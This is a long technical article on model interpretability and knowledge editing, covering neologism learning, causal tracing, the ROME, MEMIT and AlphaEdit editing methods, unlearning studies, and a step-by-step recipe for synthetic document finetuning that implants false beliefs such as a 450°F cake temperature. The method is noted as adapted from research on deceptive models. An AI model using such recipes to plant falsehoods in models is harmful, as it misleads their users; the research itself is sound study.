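1. Add a new word to the vocabulary of a trained model. Call it "zib".
2. Collect answers that share some property, such as being one sentence long. Pair them with prompts like "How do I get promoted? Give me a zib answer."
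3. Adjust only the vector for "zib", so that the model becomes more likely to give these answers than its usual ones. All the other weights stay the same.
4. Ask the model what "zib" means.
5. Put the model's explanation into a prompt in place of "zib", and check whether the answers change in the same way.

The last step, which they call plug-in evaluation, is needed because the model might simply invent a meaning. Its score is the share of the gap between the model's normal answers and the training examples that the explanation closes:

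score = (result with explanation − normal result) / (training examples − normal result).

In an early experiment on the small model Gemma-3-4B, the word stood for single-sentence answers. When the researchers asked for synonyms, the model's suggestions included "lack". Asking for "a lack answer" cut the average length from 42.9 sentences to 15.8, even though the synonym had looked like a failure. That is about 65% of the way to the training examples, which averaged 1.2 sentences. The same request also worked on Gemini-2.5-Flash, where the median length fell from 37 sentences to 4.

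They then tested seven properties more systematically. To get longer explanations, they asked the model twelve questions about each word and had a stronger model summarise the replies. These are some of the scores:

| Property of the answers | New word | Long explanation | Best synonym |
|---|---|---|---|
| A single sentence | 98% | 98% | 86% |
| Flattering the user | 103% | 100% | 33% |
| Being wrong | 103% | 127% | 24% |
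| Using the word "like" often | 103% | 32% | 5% |
| Average of all seven | 92% | 83% | 39% |

The explanations worked impressively well, given that the model had never seen a description of these properties. But the test shows only that an explanation affects a model in the right way, and a person reading it could still get the wrong idea. Hewitt and colleagues call words like "lack" machine-only synonyms, because they work on models even though people see no obvious connection. The explanation for wrong answers could also mislead a person. It was an instruction to reply with things like random words or strings of characters, which goes well beyond being wrong, yet it scored higher than the new word itself.

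Most of the properties were also ones that people already understand. The closest to a concept of the model's own was "likely", which describes an answer that a stronger Gemini model would give a higher probability than a reference answer. Prompts with a new word for this property produced such answers 67% of the time, compared with 28% for prompts with five examples instead. Anyone can understand this definition, but few people could tell which of two answers Gemini would give a higher probability. The plug-in scores don't cover this word, so it is unclear whether the model could have explained what such answers have in common.

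In a summary of this work, *Discussing Learned Concepts with Language Models*, Hewitt argues that existing human languages are inadequate for describing what models learn from trillions of words of text. An experiment on flattery and short answers can't establish this, though it may be true. He also says that nobody yet knows when models can explain their new words, and suggests that they may do worse when a concept depends less on particular words.

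### No word yet, or beyond human understanding

"People lack this concept" can mean that nobody has named it, that nobody has learned it, or that nobody could learn it. The first case is common and fairly harmless, because a longer description can replace the missing name. For example, we can describe the character counts that a model uses to break lines, even though we have no name for the concept.

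AlphaZero's concepts probably belong to the second group. Strong players apparently hadn't learned them before, but seem to have learned at least something from a few dozen puzzles. This is evidence that there are concepts people don't have yet, although it comes from one game and four exceptional players. Amateurs might not be able to learn them.

None of these studies found a concept that people are unable to learn, but they weren't designed to find one. The teachability filter removed any concept that the weaker network couldn't learn from examples, which may have excluded the concepts that are hardest for people. The neologism experiments mostly began with human concepts. So these results don't show that people can learn every concept in a model.

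Some concepts may be definable but too complicated for people to think with unaided. Suppose a model's category depended on a weighted sum of 500 measurements. A person could understand each step of the calculation but be unable to recognise a member of the category on sight. They could still use a computer to calculate the sum, and test the translation by intervening on the model.

Failing to teach people a concept would be weak evidence that they can't learn it, because the examples might be poor or the vector might not represent anything. The AlphaZero study suggests a better test, which starts by checking whether a weaker network can learn the concept from the examples. If it can, the examples must contain something learnable. If experts then had plenty of time with the same examples and still did no better than an untaught group, there would be a good case that they couldn't learn the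 concept.

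## Whether a fact must be read before it can be written

The methods described so far explain parts of a model and leave much of it unexplained. This limits what developers can put into a model only if they have to read its representations before they can change what it knows. An argument that they do might go like this:

1. To write a fact directly into a model, a developer has to know where the model holds it.
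2. The developer has to know in what form the model holds it.
3. The developer has to know what else in the model depends on it.
4. The only way to learn these things is to translate the model's representations.
5. Translations are incomplete and sometimes wrong.
6. So writing facts directly is unreliable.

"Directly" means choosing particular weights and changing them, as opposed to training the model on text. The premises about location and form concern making the change, while the premise about what else depends on the fact concerns predicting and checking the effects. For example, a developer might manage to edit a model so that it places the Eiffel Tower in Rome, without knowing that its advice about Paris hotels depends on where the tower is. They then wouldn't know to check that advice.

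The premise about location is the easiest to test. Researchers can estimate where a model holds a fact, edit the model there and elsewhere, and compare the results.

### Causal tracing

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, used a method called causal tracing to estimate where GPT-2 XL holds facts. It involves running the model three times on a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in downtown", which the model should complete with "Seattle":

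1. **Clean run:** Record every activation.
2. **Corrupted run:** Add random noise to the token vectors for "Space Needle", so that the model can no longer tell what the prompt is about.
3. **Restored run:** Keep the noise, but replace one activation with its value from the clean run. The later layers then run as usual.

The effect of the restored activation is the amount of probability it recovers:

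effect = p("Seattle" in the restored run) − p("Seattle" in the corrupted run).

Suppose the probability of "Seattle" is 0.92 in the clean run and 0.02 in the corrupted run, and restoring one activation raises it to 0.38. The effect is 0.36, which is 40% of the probability that the noise removed. Repeating this for every layer and position gives a map of which activations carry the answer.

Across 1,000 facts, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring a single activation at layer 15, at the last token of the subject's name, recovered 8.7 of those points. Activations just before the answer also had large effects, as expected, but the effect at the earlier site was a new discovery. At this earlier site, restoring the feed-forward blocks recovered up to 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention.

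Meng and colleagues concluded that feed-forward blocks in the middle layers retrieve facts about a subject as the model processes the end of the subject's name, and that attention later copies the result to the position where the model predicts the answer. They used this finding to design ROME, an editing method that changes one weight matrix in one of those blocks.

Using tracing to choose which weights to edit requires an extra assumption, because tracing identifies activations and ROME changes weights. An activation at layer 15 may carry "Seattle" because of weights in several earlier layers.

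### Editing where the fact isn't

Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested whether edits work better at the layers where tracing finds the fact in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*. They took 652 facts that GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, completed correctly. For each fact, they measured the tracing effect at different layers and used ROME to insert a false answer at each of nine layers. They scored each edit by how much it raised the false answer's probability, as a share of the largest increase possible. For example, an edit that raises the probability from 0.2 to 0.8 scores 0.6/0.8 = 0.75.

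The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in these scores. The tracing effect explained 1.6% by itself, and adding it to the choice of layer raised the total only to 94.8%. At layer 6, the usual place to edit this model, edits worked slightly worse on facts with stronger tracing effects (a correlation of −0.13). Many facts appeared to be at layers 1 to 3 or 16 to 20, yet ROME could change them by editing layer 6.

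These figures somewhat exaggerate the contrast. ROME's average score was above 96% at every layer tested except the last, so tracing had little variation to explain, and the failure at the last layer probably accounted for much of what the choice of layer explained. But Hase and colleagues also tried other editing methods and other tasks, such as erasing a fact or strengthening it. In those tests, the choice of layer explained less of the variation, 58.5% on average, and tracing still added at most 3.2 percentage points. Tracing helped most when the task copied its setup by training the model to give the true answer despite a corrupted subject.

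Hase and colleagues offer two explanations. One is that many layers could hold a given fact, even though only some do. Each layer adds to the residual stream, so an edit in one layer can outweigh what the others contribute. If layers 16 to 20 together add 5 to the score for "Paris", an edit at layer 6 that ends up adding 12 to the score for "Rome" will make "Rome" score higher. Meng and colleagues had already conjectured that any of the middle layers could store any fact equally well. The other is that tracing shows where information passes through the model, which may not be the best place to change it.

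Both studies are now mainly of historical interest because their models are so small and old. Newer results on tracing are mixed. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) studied two models that fill in masked words instead of always predicting the next one. Tracing scores closely followed how well edits worked at each layer in LLaDA (rank correlation 0.98), but much less closely in Dream (0.33). *Where Identity Lives* (2026) removed information about particular people from models that process images and text. Of the parts it updated, only the feed-forward blocks with the strongest tracing effects allowed substantial forgetting without much other damage. Updating attention removed hardly anything, even though attention also had a strong tracing effect.

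Tracing can also point to different layers for the same fact. In case studies on GPT-2 XL, *KnowledgeDebugger* traced the Eiffel Tower's location to layer 12, 16 or 20 depending on the wording of the prompt, so a developer who edits one layer would not know which to choose.

If edits work in many places, a successful edit is also weak evidence that the developer found the right place. *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?* (Wang and Veitch, 2025) showed this for truthfulness in a 7-billion-parameter model. Earlier research had used probes to pick 16 of the model's 1,024 attention heads. Adding a simple steering vector at those heads made answers more truthful, while doing the same at random heads often had no noticeable effect. But when Wang and Veitch optimized the edit for each set of heads, random heads often did as well as the chosen ones. They then tried 24 single heads and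 found 5 where an edit worked as well as finetuning the whole model, though none of the 5 had high probe accuracy.

### Changing the answer and removing the fact

An edit may override the old fact without removing it. Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024), in *Mechanistic Unlearning*, argue that the edit's location affects whether this happens. They divide recall into fact lookup, in which some feed-forward layers add information about the subject to the residual stream, such as which sport an athlete plays, and extraction, in which other components turn this information into an answer. Causal tracing scores components by their effect on the answer, so Guo and colleagues expected it to favour extraction components. Editing those might change the answer to one kind of question while leaving the old fact available for others.

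To find the lookup layers, the researchers trained probes to predict an athlete's sport at every layer of three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, and picked the layers where accuracy rose quickly. They then finetuned only the feed-forward blocks in those layers to give 16 or 64 athletes the wrong sport. For comparison, they applied the same finetuning to components chosen by causal tracing, to random components and to the whole model.

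The edits to the lookup layers held up much better. Models edited there gave the new answer far more often than the other edited models when the question was multiple-choice instead of a sentence to complete. Guo and colleagues also retrained the edited models on the original facts about half the athletes and tested them on the other half. The retraining recovered as much as 63% of the old answers after edits guided by causal tracing, but only about 20% after edits to the lookup layers.

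Probes gave a similar result. After edits guided by tracing, they could still detect the original sport in early layers almost perfectly. This comparison favours the lookup edits because Guo and colleagues had used probes to choose the lookup layers, so the multiple-choice and retraining results are more convincing. The advantage of lookup edits also depended on the task, since most choices of location worked about equally well when the researchers changed every player of one sport to golf.

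Guo and colleagues agree with Hase and colleagues about causal tracing, and found that edits guided by it often did no better than finetuning the whole model. The two groups disagree about whether this applies to every kind of localisation. Guo and colleagues' method for the sports facts involved some translation, because the probes had to detect "basketball" or "baseball" in the activations. This suggests that reading a representation can make an edit more thorough, even if it isn't necessary for changing the model's answer.

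Finer localisation may also reduce side effects. *Precise Localization of Memories* (2025) chose individual neurons to edit instead of whole layers. Its method interfered less with similar but unrelated facts than methods based on causal tracing did. The study compared complete editing methods, though, so the choice of neurons may not be the only reason.

### Models with a known storage location

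In all these experiments, nobody knew for certain where the facts were stored. Two later studies avoided this problem by choosing in advance which weights would learn the facts, but they seem to reach opposite conclusions.

In *Does Localization Inform Unlearning?*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2025) finetuned a whole model on 90% of a set of questions and answers about invented authors. They then trained it on the remaining 10%, but allowed only a random tenth of the feed-forward value vectors to change, so anything the model learned at this stage had to be in those vectors. They then tried to make the model forget that material by changing either the same vectors or a different random tenth. Across four unlearning methods and two models, changing the vectors that held the material gave no significantly better balance between forgetting it and keeping other knowledge than changing the different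 set.

In *LACUNA*, Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026) trained models on personal details of invented people, such as email addresses and driver's licence numbers. They divided the people into groups and assigned each group its own random 5% of the weights in most of the model. Within that part of the model, training on a group's data could change only the group's assigned weights. They then used an AUROC, where 0.5 is chance, to measure how well each unlearning method's changes distinguished the weights assigned to the data being unlearned from the rest.

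Boglioni and colleagues compared three existing methods for deleting personal data with a method that was given the location of the weights to change. On email addresses in the smaller of their two models, the informed method scored 0.915 and the best existing method scored 0.515, although the latter's output looked almost as good. The researchers then finetuned the models on other personal data and tried to extract the deleted addresses. The informed method leaked the fewest. For numbers such as phone numbers, however, it was no more resistant to extraction than the best existing method.

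The two results are compatible if location matters more for removing information than for hiding it. Lee and colleagues measured how much of the information the models were supposed to forget they still produced. Boglioni and colleagues also tried to recover the information, as Guo and colleagues did. Changing the wrong weights may stop a model from giving an answer, but the original weights can still hold it. This explanation is plausible but not established, because the methods in the second study also differed in their training objectives, which may account for part of the difference.

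Both studies also spread the facts across randomly chosen weights, which may not be how ordinary training stores them. Unlearning is only part of the problem of implanting knowledge. A developer who replaces a fact needs to stop the old one from interfering, but there is no earlier version to find when the new fact is about an invented person.

### Writing without reading

Ordinary training writes large amounts of knowledge into a model without anyone reading its representations. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) notes that developers only need to design the training process and almost never understand the resulting mechanisms. Training calculates how a small change to each weight would affect the model's errors, then adjusts the weights to reduce them. The developer supplies the text, and the calculation determines where the knowledge is stored and in what form.

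If the argument covers only direct editing, its conclusion matters much less, because a developer who can't edit a fact reliably could train the model on it instead. Even direct editing doesn't require anyone to read how a model stores a fact. To insert a new fact, ROME searches for a vector that makes the model give the desired answer, and nobody has to know what else the vector represents.

Developers can also find a fact's location without translating the model's representations. Causal tracing, for example, needs only the probability the model assigns to the right answer. They can even choose the location before the model learns anything. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) confined unwanted knowledge to particular weights during training so that developers could remove it later. After the removal, the model took 350 steps of finetuning to regain the knowledge, as many as a model trained on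 strictly filtered data. A model that had unlearned it after ordinary training needed fewer than 50.

The remaining premise is that a developer must know what else depends on the fact. *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning* (2026) kept the data and the unlearning algorithms the same and varied only the model. Models with less entangled representations lost less of the knowledge they were supposed to keep. A developer can change an entangled model without understanding the entanglement, but may not be able to predict what else will change.

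The developer therefore needs to check the result, whether it comes from editing or training. Asking the model questions tests only what someone thought to ask. In the experiment by Guo and colleagues, models could give the new sport while probes still found the old one in their early layers. *KnowledgeDebugger* describes another difference that a model's answers alone would not reveal. In GPT-2 XL, words associated with Elon Musk's birth in South Africa first appeared in a logit-lens readout at layer 39. After a ROME edit changed his birthplace to Germany, "Germany" was already the top word at layer 24. This is a single case, and reaching an answer earlier isn't necessarily a fault, but it suggests that the model processed the new fact differently from the old one.

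Researchers can check a model's internal representations after implanting a fact. *Believe It or Not* (2025), for example, trained models on documents containing false facts and then examined the models' activations. Such checks don't require translating all of a model's representations into human concepts. But the interpretability gap still limits them, because a check that finds no trace of the old fact may have missed it.

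## Rewriting a single fact in the weights

A developer can use model editing to make a model say that the Eiffel Tower is in Rome. The method calculates a change to a few chosen weight matrices and adds it to them. Edits often also affect facts they weren't meant to change, partly because of how the change is calculated.

### How ROME changes one fact

Meng and colleagues based ROME (Rank-One Model Editing) on causal tracing. The method changes W, the second of the two weight matrices in a feed-forward block. In the earlier description, each unit in the block had its own key and value. The arithmetic is the same here, but ROME treats the list of all the units' strengths as one key, k, and the block's whole output as one value, Wk. "Eiffel Tower" and "Louvre" produce different keys.

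After the edit, the tower's key has to return a new value v:

W′k = v.

Many matrices W′ would do this, so ROME chooses the one that disturbs the values of other keys least, measured by total squared error. There is an exact formula for it:

W′ = W + (v − Wk)(C⁻¹k)ᵀ / (kᵀC⁻¹k).

- v − Wk is the new value minus the old one.
- C is the sum of qqᵀ over the layer's other keys q, and records how heavily they use each direction. Nobody has a complete list of these keys, so Meng and colleagues estimate C from a sample of Wikipedia text.
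- C⁻¹k is the tower's key, adjusted to give less weight to directions that other keys use heavily. The symbol ᵀ turns this column of numbers into a row, so that multiplying v − Wk by it gives a matrix.
- kᵀC⁻¹k is a single number that scales the change so that the tower's key returns exactly v.

Every column of the added matrix is a multiple of the same vector, v − Wk, which is what "rank-one" means. The formula also gives the effect on any other key q:

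W′q = Wq + g(v − Wk), where g = (kᵀC⁻¹q) / (kᵀC⁻¹k).

The number g is the share of the edit that applies to q. It is 1 when q is the tower's own key and 0 when q doesn't overlap with that key after the adjustment.

In a toy layer, keys and values each have two entries, and a value's entries are its scores for "Paris" and "Rome". The matrix W returns every key unchanged, so the tower's key k = (1, 0) gives the value (1, 0). The edit should change that value to v = (0, 1), so v − Wk = (−1, 1).

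| Subject | Key | Old value | New value, ignoring C | New value with C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eiffel Tower | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | (0, 1) |
| Louvre | (0.8, 0.6) | (0.8, 0.6) | (0, 1.4) | (0.21, 1.19) |
| Colosseum | (0, 1) | (0, 1) | (0, 1) | (0.35, 0.65) |

Without C, the leak onto the Louvre is the inner product of the two keys, 0.8, and the edit places the Louvre in Rome along with the tower. C is the sum of qqᵀ over the three keys, a matrix with rows (1.64, 0.48) and (0.48, 1.36). Including it makes C⁻¹k equal to (0.68, −0.24), so the leak onto the Louvre is 0.4/0.68 = 0.59. The total squared error on the Louvre and the Colosseum falls from 1.28 to 0.94, but the edit still places the Louvre in Rome and now affects the Colosseum too. Real keys have thousands of entries, so most pairs of subjects overlap much less, but the keys for two Paris landmarks may still be similar.

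### Where the key and the new value come from

To find the tower's key, ROME runs the model on 50 short random texts, each followed by the words "Eiffel Tower", and averages the keys at the last token of the name. In a prompt like "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of", the model computes this key before it reaches the words about a city. The key therefore doesn't depend on the words after the name, and the block returns the new value even if those words are about the tower's height.

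The new value comes from optimisation. ROME substitutes a trial vector z for the block's output at the end of the name and adjusts z to minimise the average of

−log p("Rome" after the prompt)

over prompts with different random beginnings. A second term penalises any change in how the model continues "Eiffel Tower is a", so that the model still represents the tower as a tower. The optimisation leaves the weights alone, and the final z becomes v.

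The method doesn't require anyone to know what the old value meant, so if it also contained the tower's height or architect, v will preserve them only as far as the second term happens to protect them. The new value v only has to make "Rome" likely after this kind of prompt, so it need not resemble the value the model would have learned from books about a tower in Rome.

This worked very well in the first tests. Meng and colleagues wrote a benchmark of false facts called CounterFact and tried 7,500 of them on GPT-2 XL. After the edit, the false answer was more probable than the true one in 100% of cases, and in 96.4% when they rephrased the prompt. For similar subjects, which should not have changed, the true answer was still more probable in 75.4% of cases, compared with 78.1% before editing. Ordinary finetuning of one layer also inserted the false answers, but it left the true answer more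 probable for only 40.4% of similar subjects.

After an edit changed the physicist Pierre Curie's field to medicine, the model wrote that he was known for inventing the first vaccine. The edit had affected more than the word "medicine", but the model had made up the claim about the vaccine. Edits also work in only one direction, so teaching a model that the Space Needle is Seattle's landmark doesn't teach it that Seattle's landmark is the Space Needle.

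### Many facts at once, and protected keys

ROME handles one fact at a time. Meng, Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, introduced MEMIT, which inserts thousands together. Put the keys of the new facts side by side as the columns of a matrix K₁, and do the same in R for the differences between their new and old values. The change to W is

Δ = R K₁ᵀ (C₀ + K₁K₁ᵀ)⁻¹,

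where C₀ plays the role of C, multiplied by a number that sets how much the old facts count. MEMIT drops ROME's strict constraint, as *A Unified Framework for Model Editing* (2024) points out, and minimises the combined squared error on old and new facts instead. In the toy layer, counting each old key once, the tower's value would move only 40% of the way to Rome, and the model would still answer "Paris". Counting the old keys a tenth as much would move it 87% of the way, with more leakage onto the Louvre.

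MEMIT also spreads the change over several layers. In GPT-J, it first finds the activation at layer 8 that would produce the new answer. It then edits layer 3 to make a sixth of the needed change, recalculates, edits layer 4 to make a fifth of what remains, and so on up to layer 8. After MEMIT made 10,000 edits, GPT-J gave the new answer 96.7% of the time, compared with 21.0% after ROME made the same edits one by one. Accuracy on unrelated questions stayed almost the same with MEMIT, at 26.6%, but fell to 0.9% with ROME.

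AlphaEdit tries to stop the leakage altogether. Fang, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *AlphaEdit*, collect the keys of 100,000 facts from Wikipedia in a matrix K₀. They then look for directions that none of these keys use, known as the null space, and build a matrix P that removes everything else from a change. Since ΔP K₀ = 0,

(W + ΔP)K₀ = WK₀,

so the protected keys return exactly their old values. The formula for the change becomes

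R K₁ᵀP (KₚKₚᵀP + K₁K₁ᵀP + I)⁻¹,

where Kₚ holds the keys of earlier edits, which the method also tries to preserve, and the identity matrix I keeps the change small.

The protection covers only the keys on the list. Protecting the Louvre in the toy layer restricts the change to the direction (0.6, −0.8), which is at right angles to the Louvre's key. An exact edit along that direction leaves the Louvre's value unchanged but turns the Colosseum's into (1.33, −0.33), which puts the Colosseum in Paris. Protecting the Colosseum as well leaves no direction for the change, so the edit becomes impossible. Real layers have a similar problem, because 100,000 keys rarely leave any direction completely unused. Fang and colleagues therefore count a direction as free if the keys use it very little, which makes the guarantee approximate.

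They tested the methods on Llama 3 8B after 2,000 edits in sequence, using CounterFact.

| Method | New answer ahead | Same, rephrased prompt | True answer ahead for similar subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| No editing | 7.9% | 10.6% | 89.5% |
| ROME | 64.4% | 61.4% | 49.4% |
| MEMIT | 65.7% | 64.7% | 51.6% |
| AlphaEdit | 98.9% | 94.2% | 67.9% |

A model that ranked the two answers at random would score about 50% in every column, so the models edited with ROME and MEMIT performed close to chance. AlphaEdit did much better, but it still lost more than 20 percentage points on similar subjects. The comparison also depends on which model is edited. On GPT-J, MEMIT ranked the new answer higher in 98.6% of cases.

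### Facts that should change together

If the tower is in Rome, then it is also in Italy. *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (Cohen, Biran and colleagues, 2023) calls such consequences ripple effects, and provides a benchmark for them called RippleEdits. *RIPPLECOT* (2024) lists its categories, which are easiest to understand from examples:

- **Logical generalisation:** if Anna becomes Ben's sister, Ben becomes Anna's sibling.
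- **Compositionality:** the tower's country becomes Italy. The edited fact can also be a later step, as in a question about the city that contains Gustave Eiffel's most famous tower.
- **Subject aliasing:** "La Tour Eiffel" is in Rome too.
- **Preservation:** giving someone a new sibling doesn't remove the old ones.
- **Relation specificity:** the tower keeps its height.

Cohen and colleagues found that the main editing methods often missed these effects. The best results came from leaving the weights alone and stating the new fact in the prompt. This suggests the models could work out many of the consequences when they read the fact, but not when an edit had put it in the weights.

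Questions with several steps are especially hard. On the *MQuAKE* benchmark (Zhong and colleagues, 2023), most methods inserted real updates, such as a new head of state, into GPT-J almost perfectly. But accuracy on multi-step questions that used those updates was much lower than the original model's, and it fell further as the number of simultaneous edits increased. Letting the model write out its reasoning helped greatly. Once the model has written "The Eiffel Tower is in Rome", it can continue from "Rome" as it would with any other text.

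There are at least two plausible reasons why the edited fact is so hard to use silently. The model may have memorised "the Eiffel Tower is in France" separately, so changing the city leaves the country unchanged. If a question describes the tower without naming it, the model may also identify it only after the edited layer has run, so the tower's key never reaches the edited matrix. Both reasons concern how the model stores and uses knowledge, so a better reading of its representations could help.

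### Accuracy when the model writes its own answers

Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Mirage of Model Editing*, tested editing methods under more realistic conditions than earlier papers, which for years had reported success rates close to 100%. They took ordinary quiz questions that a model had answered wrongly, edited in the right answers, and asked the questions again. Across six methods, Llama-2-7b-chat answered correctly 38.5% of the time, compared with about 96% in the usual tests.

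Most of the difference comes from how the older tests scored answers. They used teacher forcing, in which the tester supplies the correct earlier words of the answer at each step, whatever the model would have written. If the answer is "Wilhelm Conrad Röntgen", the model has to produce "Conrad" after reading "Wilhelm", even if it would have started with another name. They also cut the answer off at the correct length, which hid anything the model would have added. One edited model answered "April 1st" correctly and then continued "ends at noon on April 2nd". Yang and colleagues removed these advantages one after another on Llama 3 8B:

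| Test conditions | ROME | MEMIT | Finetuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual test | 98.5% | 96.5% | 100% |
| Prompt also contains instructions | 93.0% | 90.7% | 93.7% |
| Model continues from its own words | 85.1% | 78.6% | 80.0% |
| Another model judges the whole answer | 78.3% | 70.4% | 75.1% |
| Model decides when to stop | 55.6% | 52.9% | 52.8% |

The last step causes the biggest drop, but some of that drop reflects rambling more than missing knowledge. A model that repeats "Wilhelm Conrad Röntgen" three times has learned the new fact, even though it has become worse at answering questions. The 70% to 78% in the row above may be a fairer measure of whether an edit inserted the fact. The 38.5% average on Llama 2 is also lower than the scores of the methods described here, ROME (58.5%) and MEMIT (55.2%), while two methods that add a separate memory to the model scored 1.2% and 21.6%.

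Repeated editing does far more damage. After 1,000 sequential edits with ROME or MEMIT, none of three models answered more than 0.2% of the edited questions correctly. Finetuned models answered 40.5% of them correctly on average, but at most 20% of unrelated questions. Making all 1,000 edits in one batch raised MEMIT's score, but it stayed below 30%. With five batches of 20 edits, each new batch erased much of what the first had inserted.

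The leak in ROME's formula is a partial explanation, since every edit slightly changes the values of other keys and these changes add up over a thousand edits. *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024) found that GPT-J's recall of facts about neighbouring subjects declined steadily as the edits continued. Models edited with ROME forgot almost three times as many earlier edits as those edited with MEMIT, and a single edit was more likely to disable them.

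Yang and colleagues did not test AlphaEdit, so its scores can't be compared directly with these. It was designed for long sequences of edits, and would probably do better than ROME or MEMIT. But its favourable CounterFact scores are based only on comparing the probabilities of two given answers, and a model can pass that test without being able to write the right answer.

### Damage to the geometry of related facts

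Some edits do more damage than others. Nishi, Ramesh and colleagues (2024), in *Representation Shattering in Transformers*, looked for a pattern in this damage using an artificial world of 2,048 numbered entities. They arranged the entities in three different circular orders and trained a small transformer on facts such as which entity comes two places clockwise from another in the first order. The model learned over 90% of these facts in each order, and its activations formed rings that matched the circles.

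They then used ROME to replace one correct answer with an entity one, two, three or four places away from it. To measure the damage to the rings, they compared the distances between all pairs of entities before and after the edit:

distortion = ‖D′ − D‖ / ‖D‖.

Here D is the table of distances before the edit, D′ is the table afterwards, and ‖ ‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. The results below are for the circular order that contained the edited fact.

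| Distance between old and new answer | Change in accuracy (percentage points) | Distortion |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1.5 | 1.80 |
| 2 | −67.0 | 21.93 |
| 3 | −77.1 | 26.22 |
| 4 | −77.9 | 27.90 |

A single edit could therefore ruin the model, depending on how far it moved the answer. Even edits that corrected mistakes lowered accuracy by about 22 points on average. Across those corrections, distortion accounted for about 90% of the variation in the loss.

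Nishi and colleagues think the distortion probably caused the errors, though they don't claim to have proved it. The size of the edit may instead have caused both. Moving an answer further around the ring probably makes v − Wk larger, and the leak onto every other key grows in proportion to it. The two circular orders that the edit didn't concern lost about as much accuracy as the edited one, which fits general damage at least as well as damage to one ring. The model also had only 24 dimensions for 2,048 entities, so its keys must have overlapped far more than those of a large model.

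A test on Llama 3 8B, which also arranges the months in a ring, suggests that a milder version occurs in real models. Nishi and colleagues used MEMIT to make 36 false edits, such as changing the month eight months after January from September to August, July or June. The further the false answers were from the true ones, the more the ring lost its shape and the worse the model did on a general reasoning test unrelated to calendars.

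Edits spread to facts that the model represents as similar, which may not be the ones people would consider related. *Efficiently Quantifying and Mitigating Ripple Effects in Model Editing* (2024) attributes unwanted side effects mainly to correlations between the model's internal representations, and uses those correlations to find where the model organises knowledge differently from people. A developer who changes the Eiffel Tower's location in the model would think to check the Louvre, but probably not a subject that has a similar key and no obvious connection to Paris.

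### If the Eiffel Tower is in Rome

Suppose a future method could translate every representation correctly and edit without any leakage. The developer would still have to decide which other facts should change. "The Eiffel Tower is in Rome" could describe several situations, and they have different consequences:

| Question | The tower moved last year | Gustave Eiffel built it in Rome | The sentence is from a novel |
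|---|---|---|---|
| Which country is it in? | Italy | Italy | France |
| Could people see it in Paris in 1950? | Yes | No | Yes |
| Are old photographs of it in Paris genuine? | Yes | No | Yes |
| Did Paris build it for the 1889 World's Fair? | Yes | No, unless the story is stranger still | Yes |

A new fact can often fit several different versions of the world. Hase, Hofweber and colleagues (2024) call this the problem of many possible worlds in *Fundamental Problems With Model Editing*. In their example, someone learns that Barack Obama and Justin Trudeau are compatriots. Both could be American, both Canadian, or both from a third country, and philosophers have no agreed method for deciding which of these worlds is closest to the real one. Most denials of a true fact have the same problem. If we learn only that the British prime minister no longer lives at 10 Downing Street, we can't tell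 where they live instead.

The request also lacks context. An editing algorithm usually receives only a prompt and an answer, such as "The Space Needle is in" and "London". A person told that the Space Needle is in London would want to know who said so and on what evidence. Without that information, the algorithm makes "London" more likely whether the claim came from a news report or a joke.

The right conclusion also depends on what the model already believes. If scientists report that a newly discovered animal has a backbone, two reasonable people could disagree about how likely it is to be venomous, because they may have different beliefs about other animals with backbones. With better translation, a developer could read the model's background beliefs and work out what it should conclude. But reading the model cannot reveal which Rome story the developer had in mind.

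Hase and colleagues also ran an experiment in which the correct consequences were known. They wrote 204 million tokens about a partly invented world where some facts made others more likely, such as a person's place of education and their occupation. A simple statistical model, based on counts from the same text, gave the right probabilities after each edit. Suppose an edit makes it 95% likely that someone attended a school where 60% of students become politicians, and 5% likely that they attended one where 10% do. The probability that this person is a politician should then be

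0.95 × 0.6 + 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.575.

They trained a model with 83 million parameters on the text and edited it with rank-one finetuning. When an edit should have changed the most likely answer to a related question, the model always learned the edited fact but answered that question correctly only 1% of the time. Facts about other people hardly changed.

The request in this experiment was unambiguous, so the failure must come from the model or the editing method. The model had memorised most people's occupations individually, and may never have needed to infer an occupation from a school. It was very small and couldn't handle words like "not" before the edit. Hase and colleagues think larger models might do better, but they doubt that making one answer more probable is the same as revising a belief. Training on fixed text gives a model little practice in revising what it has learned when the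 world changes.

The problem of many possible worlds has a simpler fix, at least in principle. The developer can describe the intended situation, including when and why the tower moved and what now stands in its place. A prompt with a one-word answer is too short to include that description.

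## Implanting a fact by training on documents

Synthetic document finetuning (SDF) starts with a description of a world where the new fact is true, which a one-word edit doesn't include. The developer writes the description, has a language model turn it into thousands of documents, and trains the target model on them. Like ordinary training, SDF doesn't require anyone to look for the old fact in the weights or read the model's activations.

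### From a description to 40,000 documents

Wang, Griffin and colleagues (2025), in *Modifying LLM Beliefs with Synthetic Document Finetuning*, adapted the method from earlier research on deceptive models, and *Believe It or Not* refined it six months later. One of their false facts is that cakes should bake at 450°F (232°C) instead of the usual 350°F (177°C). For this fact, the refined recipe works as follows:

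1. Write several paragraphs about a world where professional bakers use 450°F, including background, supporting evidence and consequences.
2. Break the description down into key facts.
3. Ask a language model what kinds of document might mention each fact, such as textbooks or news articles, and then for specific ideas of each kind.
4. Have it write the documents, which average about 500 tokens.
5. Have it criticise and revise each document once.
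6. Put the same short tag at the start of every document, and add an equal number of ordinary web pages.
7. Finetune the target model on the 40,000 documents and 40,000 web pages.

The last step uses the same next-token objective as a model's original training. The loss for a document with n tokens is

−(1/n) [log p(token 1) + log p(token 2) + …],

where each probability depends on the text so far. Suppose a document tells readers to preheat the oven to 450°F. If the model gives "450" a probability of 0.02, that token adds 3.9 to the total before the division by n. At a probability of 0.8 it adds only 0.2. Training lowers the loss by adjusting a LoRA adapter, a relatively small set of added weights.

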